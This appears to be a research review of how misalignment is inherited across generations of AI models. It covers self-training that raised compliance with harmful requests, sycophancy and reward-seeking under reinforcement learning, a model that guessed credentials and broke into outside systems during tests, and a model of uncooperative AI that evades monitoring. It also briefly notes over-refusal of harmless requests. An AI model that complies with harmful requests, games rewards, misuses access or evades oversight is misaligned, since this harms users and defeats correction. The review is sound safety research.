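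Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, but some that the researchers specially selected did. Mixing random harmless prompts with the harmful ones gave little protection. The table shows percentage compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" on 20 prompts.

| Harmful share of prompts | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy |
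|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| 75% | 99 | 79 | 88 | 49 |
| 50% | 94 | 98 | 84 | 48 |
| 25% | 90 | 75 | 72 | 14 |

The conditions also differed in learning rate and length of training, and each result comes from a single trained model, so this table cannot be read as a dose-response curve.

### What can these scores estimate?

Qwen3's retention ratio is 97/31, or about 3.1, but this number has little meaning, partly because it depends heavily on the benchmark. In the off-policy experiment with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Qwen3's score rose by a factor of 2.7 on SORRY-Bench and 4.9 on StrongREJECT.

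The ratio also doesn't cover a fixed number of generations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured misalignment on a separate set of questions after each epoch, or pass through the 20 prompts. They excluded models that gave nonsensical answers more than 5 per cent of the time, then reported the epoch with the highest misalignment. The figure of 97 per cent therefore describes a peak rather than an equilibrium. (The same rule makes the control more convincing, because the control cue produced no large increase even at its worst epoch.)

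For Qwen3 with "Excellent", the worst epoch was the sixth in off-policy training and the fiftieth in on-policy training. Each prompt produces one update, so these models had received 120 and 1,000 updates, respectively.

Even if we count each epoch as one generation, the starting and final scores are compatible with almost any slope. All four processes below raise compliance from 31 to 97 per cent in six epochs.

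| Process | Start | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.5, b = 0.49 | 31% | 65% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| R = 1, b = 0.11 | 31% | 42% | 64% | 86% | 97% |
| R = 1.2, b = 0.004 | 31% | 38% | 55% | 80% | 97% |
| Equal steps in log-odds | 31% | 48% | 79% | 94% | 97% |

The intermediate scores could rule out some of these. The paper reports them only in plots, which show that misalignment builds up over the rounds but are a poor basis for fitting a slope. Even exact values would not give a consistent slope if the process is curved. In the last row, the three-score estimator gives a slope of 1.03 at the start and 0.54 at the end, although every epoch follows the same process.

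We would learn more from copies of one model that start at different levels of compliance. The six sizes of Qwen3 can't replace those copies, because size may also affect how much compliance a model gains. The smaller models started out more compliant and gained less, so a line fitted to all six would make inheritance look weak or even negative.

A model's compliance rate may not determine what it passes on. In another control, the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout and reused its 20 safe answers, and the student's compliance didn't rise. If only the teacher's compliance rate mattered, replacing the teacher with this equally safe student wouldn't raise compliance either, however many times this was repeated. But compliance did rise in the recursive experiments, so the updated teachers must have differed from the original in some way that their compliance rate did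 not yet show.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that recursion amplifies the shift. The trained models differed from the originals mostly in those first words. But this control froze both the teacher and the answers. Testing a frozen teacher that writes new answers in every round would show whether freezing the teacher or freezing the answers matters.

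An S-shaped map could describe such a process. Suppose that each model has a hidden tendency to comply, *z*, which follows the linear model, and that its compliance rate is

e = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

When *z* rises from −6 to −4, compliance goes from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, which a small audit could easily miss. The same increase from −1 to 1 takes it from 27 to 73 per cent. The last row of the table is a case of this model in which *z* has a slope of 1 and rises by 0.71 per epoch. It is also possible that *z* rises only in lineages above a certain threshold. Scores from a single starting point aren't enough to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise.

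A developer who checked the training answers only at the start of self-training would have found nothing wrong. Checking them in every round would have revealed the problem, because compliance on the 20 training prompts rose as training went on. The probabilities of the answers' first words might reveal it sooner.

### A theory of repeated curation

Models don't usually train on everything they write, because people choose which outputs to keep. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop with two curators. The model's owner selects some of its outputs, and the next model trains on them. The public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share, and these go back into the pool of training data.

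The theory assumes that each curator assigns every possible output a fixed reward. Curators choose from random pools of outputs by the Bradley-Terry rule, which makes the chance of selecting an output proportional to the exponential of its reward. The theory also assumes that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly, and that generated data eventually far outweighs the original human data.

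The outputs that survive depend on the favourites of the two curators, the owner and the public, meaning the outputs each rewards most. If they share any favourites, only the shared ones remain. If they share none, only those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best remain. All other outputs disappear exponentially fast, and the remaining ones keep the relative proportions they had in the first model.

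Falahati and colleagues also prove that when curators favour different outputs, no process of this kind can at once preserve the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same end state from every starting point.

A simplified case shows what this means for estimating retention. Suppose that outputs are either safe or unsafe and that a single curator gives safe ones a reward higher by *d*. If the curator chooses from large pools, the odds of an unsafe output shrink by a factor of exp(−d) in each generation:

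log-odds(n+1) = log-odds(n) − d

The slope in log-odds is exactly 1, and the curator's preference takes the place of new error. With d = 0.5, an error rate of 0.30 falls to 0.206 in one lineage and an error rate of 0.10 falls to 0.063 in another, so the slope in error rates is 0.72. An analyst using error rates could reasonably conclude that more than a quarter of the inherited difference fades each generation, although the difference in log-odds stays the same.

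If the curator is indifferent (d = 0), both lineages stay where they started. They have no common equilibrium, and b/(1 − R) becomes 0/0. An analyst who saw them settled at 0.30 and 0.10 and assumed R was below 1 would wrongly infer that they had different amounts of new error. Once unsafe outputs have disappeared, an analyst can no longer tell from the scores whether the curator's preference was strong or weak.

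With two curators, the scores may not show who is responsible. If the owner and the public take turns reweighting the model's outputs, their preferences add up, and the error rates reflect only the sum. The owner would also lose priority, because a public with strong enough preferences could outweigh the owner. The result for curators with no shared favourites therefore depends on exactly how the public's choices return to the training data. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, the owner preferred answers of three or four words and the public preferred five or six. The answers settled at around four words, as the theory predicts.

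The theory covers selection but not accidental changes in training. Nobody selected unsafe answers in the self-distillation experiments, so the theory can't explain why those models became misaligned.

### When self-training makes models safer

The same method can improve safety if the context tells the model to refuse. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the original model as the teacher and instructed it to identify what was harmful about a request and refuse. The student trained without this instruction and learned from only about 2 per cent of the words it generated, mainly those at which the teacher would have started to refuse or discuss risk.

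After training, Qwen3-1.7B handled 91 per cent of harmful requests safely, up from 54 per cent. This improvement was 1.37 times the one that the instruction produced in the teacher (a transfer ratio of 1.37), which implies that the teacher handled about 81 per cent safely. For Qwen3-4B, the ratio was 1.03. Liu and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to the selective training, which left out the teacher's hesitations and changes of style.

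With only one teacher for each student, these ratios don't show that R is above 1.

The main method keeps the teacher frozen. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers trained on all the words and replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps. The student handled 91.6 per cent of harmful requests safely, compared with 83.5 per cent with a frozen teacher, so refreshing the teacher roughly halved the share handled unsafely. But the average score on reasoning tests fell from 60.5 to 55.4 per cent. The main training runs lasted 200 steps. If this one did too, the student learned from only one refreshed teacher, and we can't tell whether a second refresh would have halved the unsafe share again.

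Safety on harmful requests is only part of alignment. In the main experiment, the share of harmless requests that Qwen3-1.7B refused rose from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. The comparison of frozen and refreshed teachers doesn't include this figure, so some of the apparent gain may come from a model that refuses too many requests.

In both sets of experiments, updating the teacher strengthened a change that had already begun. An instruction to refuse made models safer, as did the control cue in some cases, while "Excellent" made them less safe. Developers can't always predict the direction of the change by testing the context on the original model, because "Excellent" did not make that model more compliant.

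*STAR-S* (2026) uses a more direct safeguard. A model trains for three rounds on its own reasoning about safety rules, and a filter discards any answer that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The filter is a form of developer correction within each round, so any slope would include its effect.

Early results from a Harvard course project, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, also suggest that training models on their own regenerated outputs can make them more aligned and coherent. The starting model and the method may both matter. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to answer similarly across related inputs or repeated attempts at the same input. They applied these to 108 models that they had deliberately misaligned, and the outcomes varied significantly. This makes some sense, since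 making a model more consistent could strengthen whichever tendency is already dominant.

Sometimes the effect is too small to detect. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems. Refusals appeared to fall by 10 percentage points in a test with ten harmful prompts, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second change was statistically significant on its own, but neither of the other repeats reproduced it. The researchers concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

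They also put an untrained copy of the model through the same tests. When it answered each problem once per test, this copy appeared to forget 9 of 200 mathematics problems and learn 6 new ones between two tests, although it had not changed. Every self-training lineage needs a control like this, because an analyst could mistake such fluctuations for new error. The increases of more than 60 points in progressive misalignment are far too large to be this kind of noise.

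### Model collapse

Self-training can't continue indefinitely without fresh data or some other safeguard. Models that train repeatedly on generated text tend to lose quality and diversity, and may end up repeating themselves or writing nonsense. Researchers call this model collapse. Roe and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing real data with the generated data prevented it.

Collapse may limit how far misalignment can grow. Roe and colleagues call it a partial shield because their models tended to break down when a trait grew. But the self-distilled models complied with almost every harmful request while they could still write clearly and solve mathematics problems. They produced degenerate text, such as repetitions of the feedback, only after further training.

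Model collapse limits how many generations can be used to estimate alignment retention. Excluding collapsed models is sensible because a judge may not score nonsense reliably, but it also removes the generations that would show where the lineage was heading. Coherence therefore needs its own score in every round.

The training signal is no substitute for that score. Xu and colleagues also rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In all three runs it collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. Just before the final collapse in one run, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent. Over the same update, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

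## What changes a trait within one round of training?

A retention slope compares the models at the start and end of a generation, but there may be thousands of small weight updates between them. If researchers understood how a trait changes from one update to the next, they might be able to predict a lineage's slope and new error without waiting several generations to estimate them.

George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the equation also holds for a language model, with the model's possible outputs as the population.

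### The Price equation

Give every output a trait score *s*, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. An update changes the output's probability from p to p′, and the ratio ω = p′/p is above 1 if the output became more likely. The trait level *T* is the average score, with each output weighted by its probability. If the scores also change, from s to s′, the new level is the sum of p′ × s′, which is the average of ω × s′ under the old probabilities. The change in the trait level is therefore

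ΔT = avg(ω × s′) − avg(s) = [avg(ω × s) − avg(s)] + avg(ω × (s′ − s))

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1. That makes the part in square brackets the covariance of ω and s:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + avg(ω × (s′ − s))

The covariance term, called selection, is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more probable. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given output.

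Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, a flattering one with probability 0.2 and a frank one with probability 0.8, and an update changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 and 0.875. Selection is 0.2 × 1.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.1. This is the whole change, because a flattering text is equally flattering whichever model wrote it.

Now suppose the score comes from a probe of the model's activations, and the update lowers the probe's reading on the flattering answer from 1 to 0.9. Transmission is 0.2 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.03, so the trait level rises by only 0.07, to 0.27.

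In the owl lineages, the keyword screen scored text, so any change in its score came from selection. The activation probe was applied to fixed prompts, whose probabilities never changed, so any change in its score came from transmission. There was therefore no reason to expect the two scores to fade at the same rate.

The equation is true of any two models by algebra alone, including a parent and its successor. But its two terms don't correspond to the retention slope and new error. For a trait scored on text, everything that alters the model's answers counts as selection, whether it is a fading inherited fault or a new one from mislabelled data. To get the slope, we need two parents, A and B, and the change that follows each:

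R = 1 + (ΔT for A − ΔT for B)/(T for A − T for B)

R is above 1 if the parent with more of the trait also gains more of it, and below 1 if that parent gains less.

### Traits that hitchhike on a reward

Training can make a trait more or less common in a language model even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Something similar happens in animal breeding. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

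The study examined reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. It began with a simulation of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality that was correlated with the trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

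The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with about half a billion weights. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a supposed user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and a control had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with different random seeds.

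The researchers measured sycophancy on 512 other questions with two different wrong hints, asking each question once with each hint. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested something else. They then estimated the selection term for every update from the probabilities that the models before and after the update assigned to the same answers, and added up the estimates.

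Averaged over the three seeds, the final total was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint. Averaging could, however, hide errors in individual runs that partly cancel out. One of the three models ended up following almost every wrong hint when the training hints were right half the time, and two of the three did at both 75 and 90 per cent. With less accurate hints or none, the final effect was near zero.

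This sycophancy may not have been a hitchhiker in the same sense as a fox's ears, because following the hint directly earned reward. With four options, a model that can't yet do the arithmetic will be right 25 per cent of the time if it guesses and 90 per cent of the time if it follows a hint that is 90 per cent accurate. The Price equation can't be used to distinguish a trait that earns reward from one that merely accompanies something that does, because the covariance is the same in both cases. The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the trait, because a trait that earns reward will probably return if training continues unchanged. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward, which would be a form of developer correction within a single round.

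The equation also worked for features inside a model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics for 20 updates and tracked 15 patterns in its activations. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, with a fitted slope of 1.02. But they had frozen the layers that produced these patterns, which set transmission to zero. Transmission was also zero in the sycophancy experiment, because the scores depended only on the text. Neither experiment therefore tested the transmission term, which would matter in ordinary training if the model's internal representation of a trait changed.

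These estimates also depend on comparing similar models. Suppose that over a whole round of training, each of the 200 words in an answer becomes about 5 per cent more likely. The ratio ω for that answer is then 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A few such answers would dominate the average, and a modest sample might include none of them. Applying the method to a whole generation would therefore require many intermediate versions of the model.

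### What would turn the equation into a forecast?

Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as accounting rather than forecasting. Computing ω requires the model after the update, and by then anyone can measure the trait directly. A forecast needs a rule that predicts the next selection and transmission terms from what is known now, which they call a closure.

One simple assumption is that a round of training always multiplies the odds of an output with the trait by the same factor. In the two-answer example, the odds of flattery rose from 0.2/0.8 to 0.3/0.7, a factor of about 1.71. If the same factor applies to other parents, multiplying a parent's odds by it gives the successor's odds.

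| Two parents' rates | Successors' rates | Retention slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1.7% and 3.4% | 1.68 |
| 20% and 40% | 30% and 53% | 1.17 |
| 60% and 80% | 72% and 87% | 0.76 |

This is the process described in the theory of repeated curation, except that the reward replaces the curator and selects for the fault. When the reward favours a rare fault, the slope is well above 1, so a low error rate does not protect against it. When the reward disfavours the fault, the pattern reverses, with a slope below 1 at low rates and above 1 at high rates. The fault rate still falls towards zero in every lineage that starts below 100 per cent.

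The sycophancy experiment is evidence against such a simple rule. Within each condition, all three runs started from the same model and used the same reward, but some became almost completely sycophantic and others did not. A rule that uses only the starting level of sycophancy and the recipe could not have predicted which would. A likely reason for the difference is that following hints competed with learning arithmetic. The control without hints eventually answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly, and a model that accurate gains nothing from hints that are right 90 per cent of the time. A better rule would have to track arithmetic skill as well as sycophancy, and even then chance might determine which strategy the model learned first.

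The internal features didn't follow a constant rule either. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally moved in the expected direction, but most of that movement happened by about the fifth update, while the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. Early correlations predicted the direction of a feature's change much better than its size.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how the starting model shapes the result of reinforcement learning, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The more often a model already shows a behaviour, the more chances that behaviour has to earn reward, so a small inherited difference can grow. In a lineage, this would raise the slope for any trait that the reward favours.

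It is also hard to predict which other traits will change. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports a contest based on 24 tendencies. Researchers had fine-tuned models to increase or decrease each tendency and measured how the others changed. Contestants and the organisers submitted theories of these side effects, which were scored by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. The highest achievable score was 0.85. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30, and the best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36, or 0.28 if the predictions it left blank count as zeros. These theories have some predictive value, but far too little to forecast a particular trait with confidence.

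Biologists have had similar trouble forecasting change in populations they can observe directly. *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change* (Postma, 2026) reports that the number of eggs wild great tits lay evolved in the direction selection favoured, but less than models of adaptation predicted. Forecasts improved greatly once they included birds arriving from elsewhere. A successor model also takes in material from outside its lineage, such as new human text or another company's outputs, and a forecast based only on selection among the parent's outputs would miss the effect of that material.

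### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more recent framework meant to explain where selection comes from. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

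The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One is reward-seeking, where the model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its developers intended. Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over ten environments. A strategy that works in all ten can benefit from every update, while a trick that works in only one can benefit from about 100.

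This forecast covers only which of two training plans will produce more reward-seeking, whereas a succession model requires an estimate of how much the successor will have. That amount depends on at least two other things. The first is how common reward-seeking was at the start. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, which preceded the framework, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety. The second, raised in a comment on *Physics of RL*, is whether reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment makes it more common in others. If it doesn't, this general strategy loses its advantage.

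The evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in an RL run were more inclined to side with their grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it shows that RL doesn't always have this effect.

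If the prediction is right, new error won't be constant over a lineage whose developers keep adding training environments. Reward-seeking could rise from one release to the next even if nothing were inherited, and an analyst who assumed a constant b might attribute the trend to a high R.

### Which training stage moves values?

Companies usually train a model in several stages, and how a trait changes may depend on the stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference optimisation, using DPO or one of two other methods. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

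SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When the 3-billion-weight Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. With Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, this is another case of a trait inherited through a teacher's data.

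Preference optimisation with a standard dataset usually had less effect, and the researchers conclude that it rarely realigns values, though their results are more mixed than that suggests. Across three methods and three topics, most stances moved by about 0.1 or less, but one method raised support on climate change by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than half of the 0.38 from SFT.

Their explanation for the small changes fits the Price equation well. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard dataset expressed nearly the same values, so the training signal had little covariance with any stance. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference optimisation did reshape the models, and different algorithms gave different results. Late training stages can therefore change a trait, but they have little effect on it if what they reward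 is unrelated to it.

For succession models, this suggests that the main route of inheritance depends on the parent's role in training. A parent that writes the SFT answers can set its successor's stances early on, while one that only ranks answers may have little influence on a trait that hardly varies among them. However, the experiments used small models and measured stances on political questions rather than failures of alignment.

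### Do good traits persist under later training?

Hitchhiking can also help developers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. One model used these conversations for 5 per cent of its RL and standard data for the rest, while a comparison model used the same computing power on standard data alone.

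The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did statistically significantly better on 30 and worse on 3. In a narrower test, the special conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code.

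The slope for one alignment trait is a poor substitute for the slope for another. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107, though that is more than chance would produce.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with beneficial training stayed better aligned, and its alignment declined less. If it also started ahead, the gap between the two models widened, which corresponds to a retention slope above 1 for that round. But the researchers say more work is needed to isolate the cause. The two models differed in their training as well as their starting scores, so another pair with the same starting gap might behave differently.

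An outside replication found that the benefits depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, made their own training data because OpenAI's was not public. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on alignment tests and became more resistant to prompts that assign it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

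These persistence tests continued training the same weights. If a company starts its next model from new weights, a trait that resists harmful fine-tuning could still disappear between releases unless the data or the training pipeline carries it over.

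## What do the release histories of frontier models show?

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model with a different parent, so evidence about full releases has to come from records that people made for other purposes. With each major model, developers publish a system card that describes their tests and often includes scores for several older models as well as the new one. Some developers also report how often automated monitors flag misbehaviour in real use, and outside researchers have asked many versions of commercial and open models the same questions.

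Anthropic's automated audit provides some of the most detailed comparisons. For the September 2026 card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model. An investigator model tried to draw out misbehaviour in simulated situations, and a judge model scored the transcripts on several dozen scales with a maximum of 10. The models in a card are tested on the same scenarios and scored by the same judge, so their scores are comparable.

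### Why releases are a looser kind of generation

In the owl lineages, the researchers knew each student's teacher, used the same training method throughout and never corrected a fault. Outsiders rarely know which models supplied the training data for commercial releases, and developers keep changing their training methods and try to remove the faults they find.

During Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, such as passwords, and related cheating appeared in tasks outside the training set. Anthropic then removed the faulty tasks from future training. If the next model guesses credentials less often, the correction probably worked, but we won't know how much of the habit it would have inherited without the correction.

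With corrections of this kind, and an audit that detects every error, the linear model becomes

e(n+1) = (R − K) × e(n) + b + noise

A series of releases can therefore reveal at most the difference between R and K. A value of 0.35 could mean that successors inherit 35 per cent of a difference in alignment and nobody corrects any of it, or that they would inherit all of it but developers remove 65 per cent.

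### A model with two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI's 2026 model is the most ambitious attempt so far to fit a theory of succession to release data. It divides AI labour into a cooperative pool, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and an uncooperative pool, which makes this harder. A single AI model can contribute to both, so one that acts uncooperatively in 5 per cent of its tasks adds 5 per cent of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

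Leakage, *k*, is the rate at which people and cooperative AI systems produce uncooperative systems by accident. Self-propagation, *S*, is how effectively uncooperative labour reproduces itself, with 1 meaning as effectively as cooperative labour. Developers find and fix a fraction *F* of the resulting misbehaviour. This leaves

new uncooperative labour = (1 − F) × [k × (cooperative + human labour) + S × uncooperative labour]

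Dividing by all new labour gives the uncooperative share of what is now being built. The existing pool's share moves towards this figure as new systems replace old ones. *F* also changes over time, because cooperative labour improves monitoring and uncooperative labour produces ways to evade it.

The retention slope has a close counterpart in this equation. EleutherAI starts with five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour. With its central values, if two AI workforces differed by 10 percentage points in their uncooperative shares, the systems they help to build would differ by only about 1.2 points, because people do most of the work. Once human labour is negligible, the difference would be about 7 points, even if *F* stayed the same. Inheritance therefore gets stronger as AI takes over its own development, so EleutherAI predicts that the trend in observed misbehaviour will start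 to bend upwards unless developers put more effort into suppressing it.

### Which values come from data?

The table shows where EleutherAI's main central estimates come from.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Measured, but mostly outside real AI development |
| Share of misbehaviour that developers detect | 50% | Assumed, within a range of 30 to 90% |
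| True uncooperative share | 5% | Inferred from the two values above |
| Half-life of known faults | about 4 months | Measured from five Anthropic cards |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Inferred from growth in revenue, computing power and efficiency |
| Fix rate | 1.27 | Inferred from the half-life and doubling time |
| Leakage from human labour | 0.062 | Inferred, assuming today's share is at equilibrium |
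| Leakage from AI labour | 0.062 | Assumed equal to human leakage |
| Self-propagation | 1 | Assumed |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Assumed |

The figure of 2.5 per cent combines OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations with Google DeepMind's tests of sabotage by Gemini models. Gemini sabotaged 2 to 3 per cent of simulated coding and research tasks, but a fraction of 1 per cent in more natural scenarios.

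The fix rate is the number of half-lives that fit into one doubling of AI labour. At a fix rate of 1.27, developers have fixed about 56 per cent of the problems they have detected. Since they detect half of all misbehaviour, *F* is about 0.28.

Leakage can then be calculated. If new systems are 5 per cent uncooperative after developers have intercepted 28 per cent of the misbehaviour, they must have been about 6.9 per cent uncooperative beforehand (0.05/0.72). Existing uncooperative AI accounts for only about 0.8 percentage points of this, because it does so little of the work. The remaining 6.1 points (0.061) must be leakage, close to the published value of 0.062.

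The same calculation shows that we can learn little about inheritance from today's data. The current uncooperative share of 5 per cent could be explained by a leakage of 0.069 if uncooperative labour didn't reproduce itself at all, or by a leakage of 0.053 if it reproduced itself twice as well as cooperative labour. In the first case, the share would stay near 5 per cent in the long run, but in the second, uncooperative labour would take over.

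EleutherAI gives two reasons for setting self-propagation to 1. New training pipelines inherit much from old ones regardless of the old ones' faults, and each pool could copy any strategy that works for the other. Neither reason is strong evidence for a particular number. EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today doesn't propagate itself effectively, but it calibrates self-propagation as if all misbehaviour did. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative pool settles at around 1.5 per cent instead of about 25 per cent.

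The equilibrium also depends on the feedback between misbehaviour and monitoring. In the full model, evasion reduces the fraction of misbehaviour that developers intercept from 28 per cent to about 19 per cent, which gives an equilibrium of about 25 per cent. If developers kept intercepting 28 per cent, the equilibrium would be about 16 per cent.

Better data on the fix rate would not be enough to predict the uncooperative share, because the share also depends on self-propagation, which nobody has measured. Lowering self-propagation from 1 to below 0.7 would bring the share under 10 per cent. Doing the same by raising the fix rate would take a sixfold increase, and even an extremely high rate would leave the share at about 8 per cent, because developers can't fix what they haven't detected.

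### What the four-month half-life measures

EleutherAI estimated the half-life from the cards for five Claude models: Fable 5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Each card reports scores for several generations of models on the same version of the audit. The lowest possible score is 1, so EleutherAI subtracted 1 from each score before fitting an exponential decline. A fall from 3 to 2 therefore counts as a halving.

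EleutherAI assumes one major release about every six months. With a half-life of four months, the factor per release is

0.5^(6/4) ≈ 0.35

The five cards gave fix rates from about 1.1 to 2.0. These imply half-lives of roughly 4.5 to 2.5 months and factors of 0.40 to 0.19 per release.

The 0.35 figure is a retention ratio for faults that Anthropic already knew how to look for, not the retention slope. It reflects everything developers did to remove those faults, as well as any new faults of the same kinds. The scores measure average severity on a scale rather than how often a model misbehaves. Each card covers so few models that the short-series bias would affect any slope fitted to its scores.

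A fixed audit can also miss faults that arise in new kinds of training. In the September card, Anthropic reports how often models misused credentials, or searched for credentials they shouldn't have, during reinforcement learning. On a fixed set of tasks that the earliest models also trained on, every model did so in fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 never did. But Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.43 per cent of episodes across all its training tasks, including newer ones.

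### Do newer audits find more misbehaviour?

If audits are becoming more sensitive, a newer one should find more misbehaviour in an old model whose weights haven't changed. EleutherAI followed individual models across successive Anthropic cards and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. Two AI models read these scores off bar charts, with an estimated error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. An error of 0.2 is large for low scores, since a score of 1.5 is only 0.5 points above the minimum.

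Another explanation is possible, because Anthropic changed more than the audit's sensitivity. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview had 2,300 sessions, compared with about 4,100 in September, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's April 2026 card. By April, Anthropic had also added scenarios and scales for attempts to escape a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for testing. The judge model also changes from card to card. Anthropic warns that on some scales the absolute scores reflect the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

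Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary scenarios and 10 per cent of difficult ones. An audit that detects all misbehaviour would give it a score of 2.8 per cent if one scenario in ten is difficult, and 4.4 per cent if three in ten are. Scores can rise without any improvement in detection, so rising scores fit EleutherAI's prediction but don't establish that older audits missed misbehaviour. Applying the new judge to the old transcripts would help to distinguish missed misbehaviour from a harder mix of scenarios.

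Comparing scores from different models' cards is risky, because the audit may have changed between them. If misbehaviour falls to 0.35 of its previous level but the new audit gives scores 1.5 times as high for the same behaviour, it will appear to fall only to 0.53. Outside researchers can't always repeat the comparison, because Anthropic doesn't keep every past model publicly available, as its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* explains.

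The record of a model's real incidents can also change after its release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs in which the model had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. Anyone who had used the original count as a parent model's score would have had to revise it.

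### Three declining series

OpenAI uses monitors to check models' written reasoning in real use for signs of deception. EleutherAI cites flag rates of about 4.8 per cent for o3 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 thinking, a ratio of 0.33. The change per generation depends on which releases count as generations. If GPT-5 was the only one in between, the rate fell to an average of 0.58 times its previous value with each generation. Counting GPT-5.1 as well raises that figure to 0.69.

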